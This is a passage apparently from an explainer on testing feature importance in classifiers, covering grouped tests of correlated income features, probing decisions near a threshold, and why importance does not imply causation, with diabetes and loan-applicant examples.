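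Testing the copies as a group often works better. The analyst redraws or masks gross and net income together, and a significant result shows that at least one of them matters. The test doesn't show which, but an applicant may not care whether the classifier used income before or after tax. If the analyst can query the classifier, she can also change one of the two by a few pounds near the threshold and see whether the decision changes.

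### Changing a feature in the world

None of these tests by itself shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in real life. Burk and colleagues warn that even a correctly measured importance does not imply that the feature causes the outcome. In the breakfast example, the amount of carbohydrate is unrelated to who has diabetes. A conditional test on the true class would still detect it, because a high glucose level is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast. But eating a smaller breakfast that morning would not have changed who had the disease.

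Tests that query a classifier change one feature and leave the rest alone, but people can rarely change just one. When a refused loan applicant moves to a better-paid job, her income rises but her length of employment falls to zero. A classifier that uses both features might refuse her again, even though raising her income alone would have got her the loan. To predict the new decision, an analyst needs to know how changing jobs affects all the features the classifier uses. The analyst can't learn this by querying the classifier.
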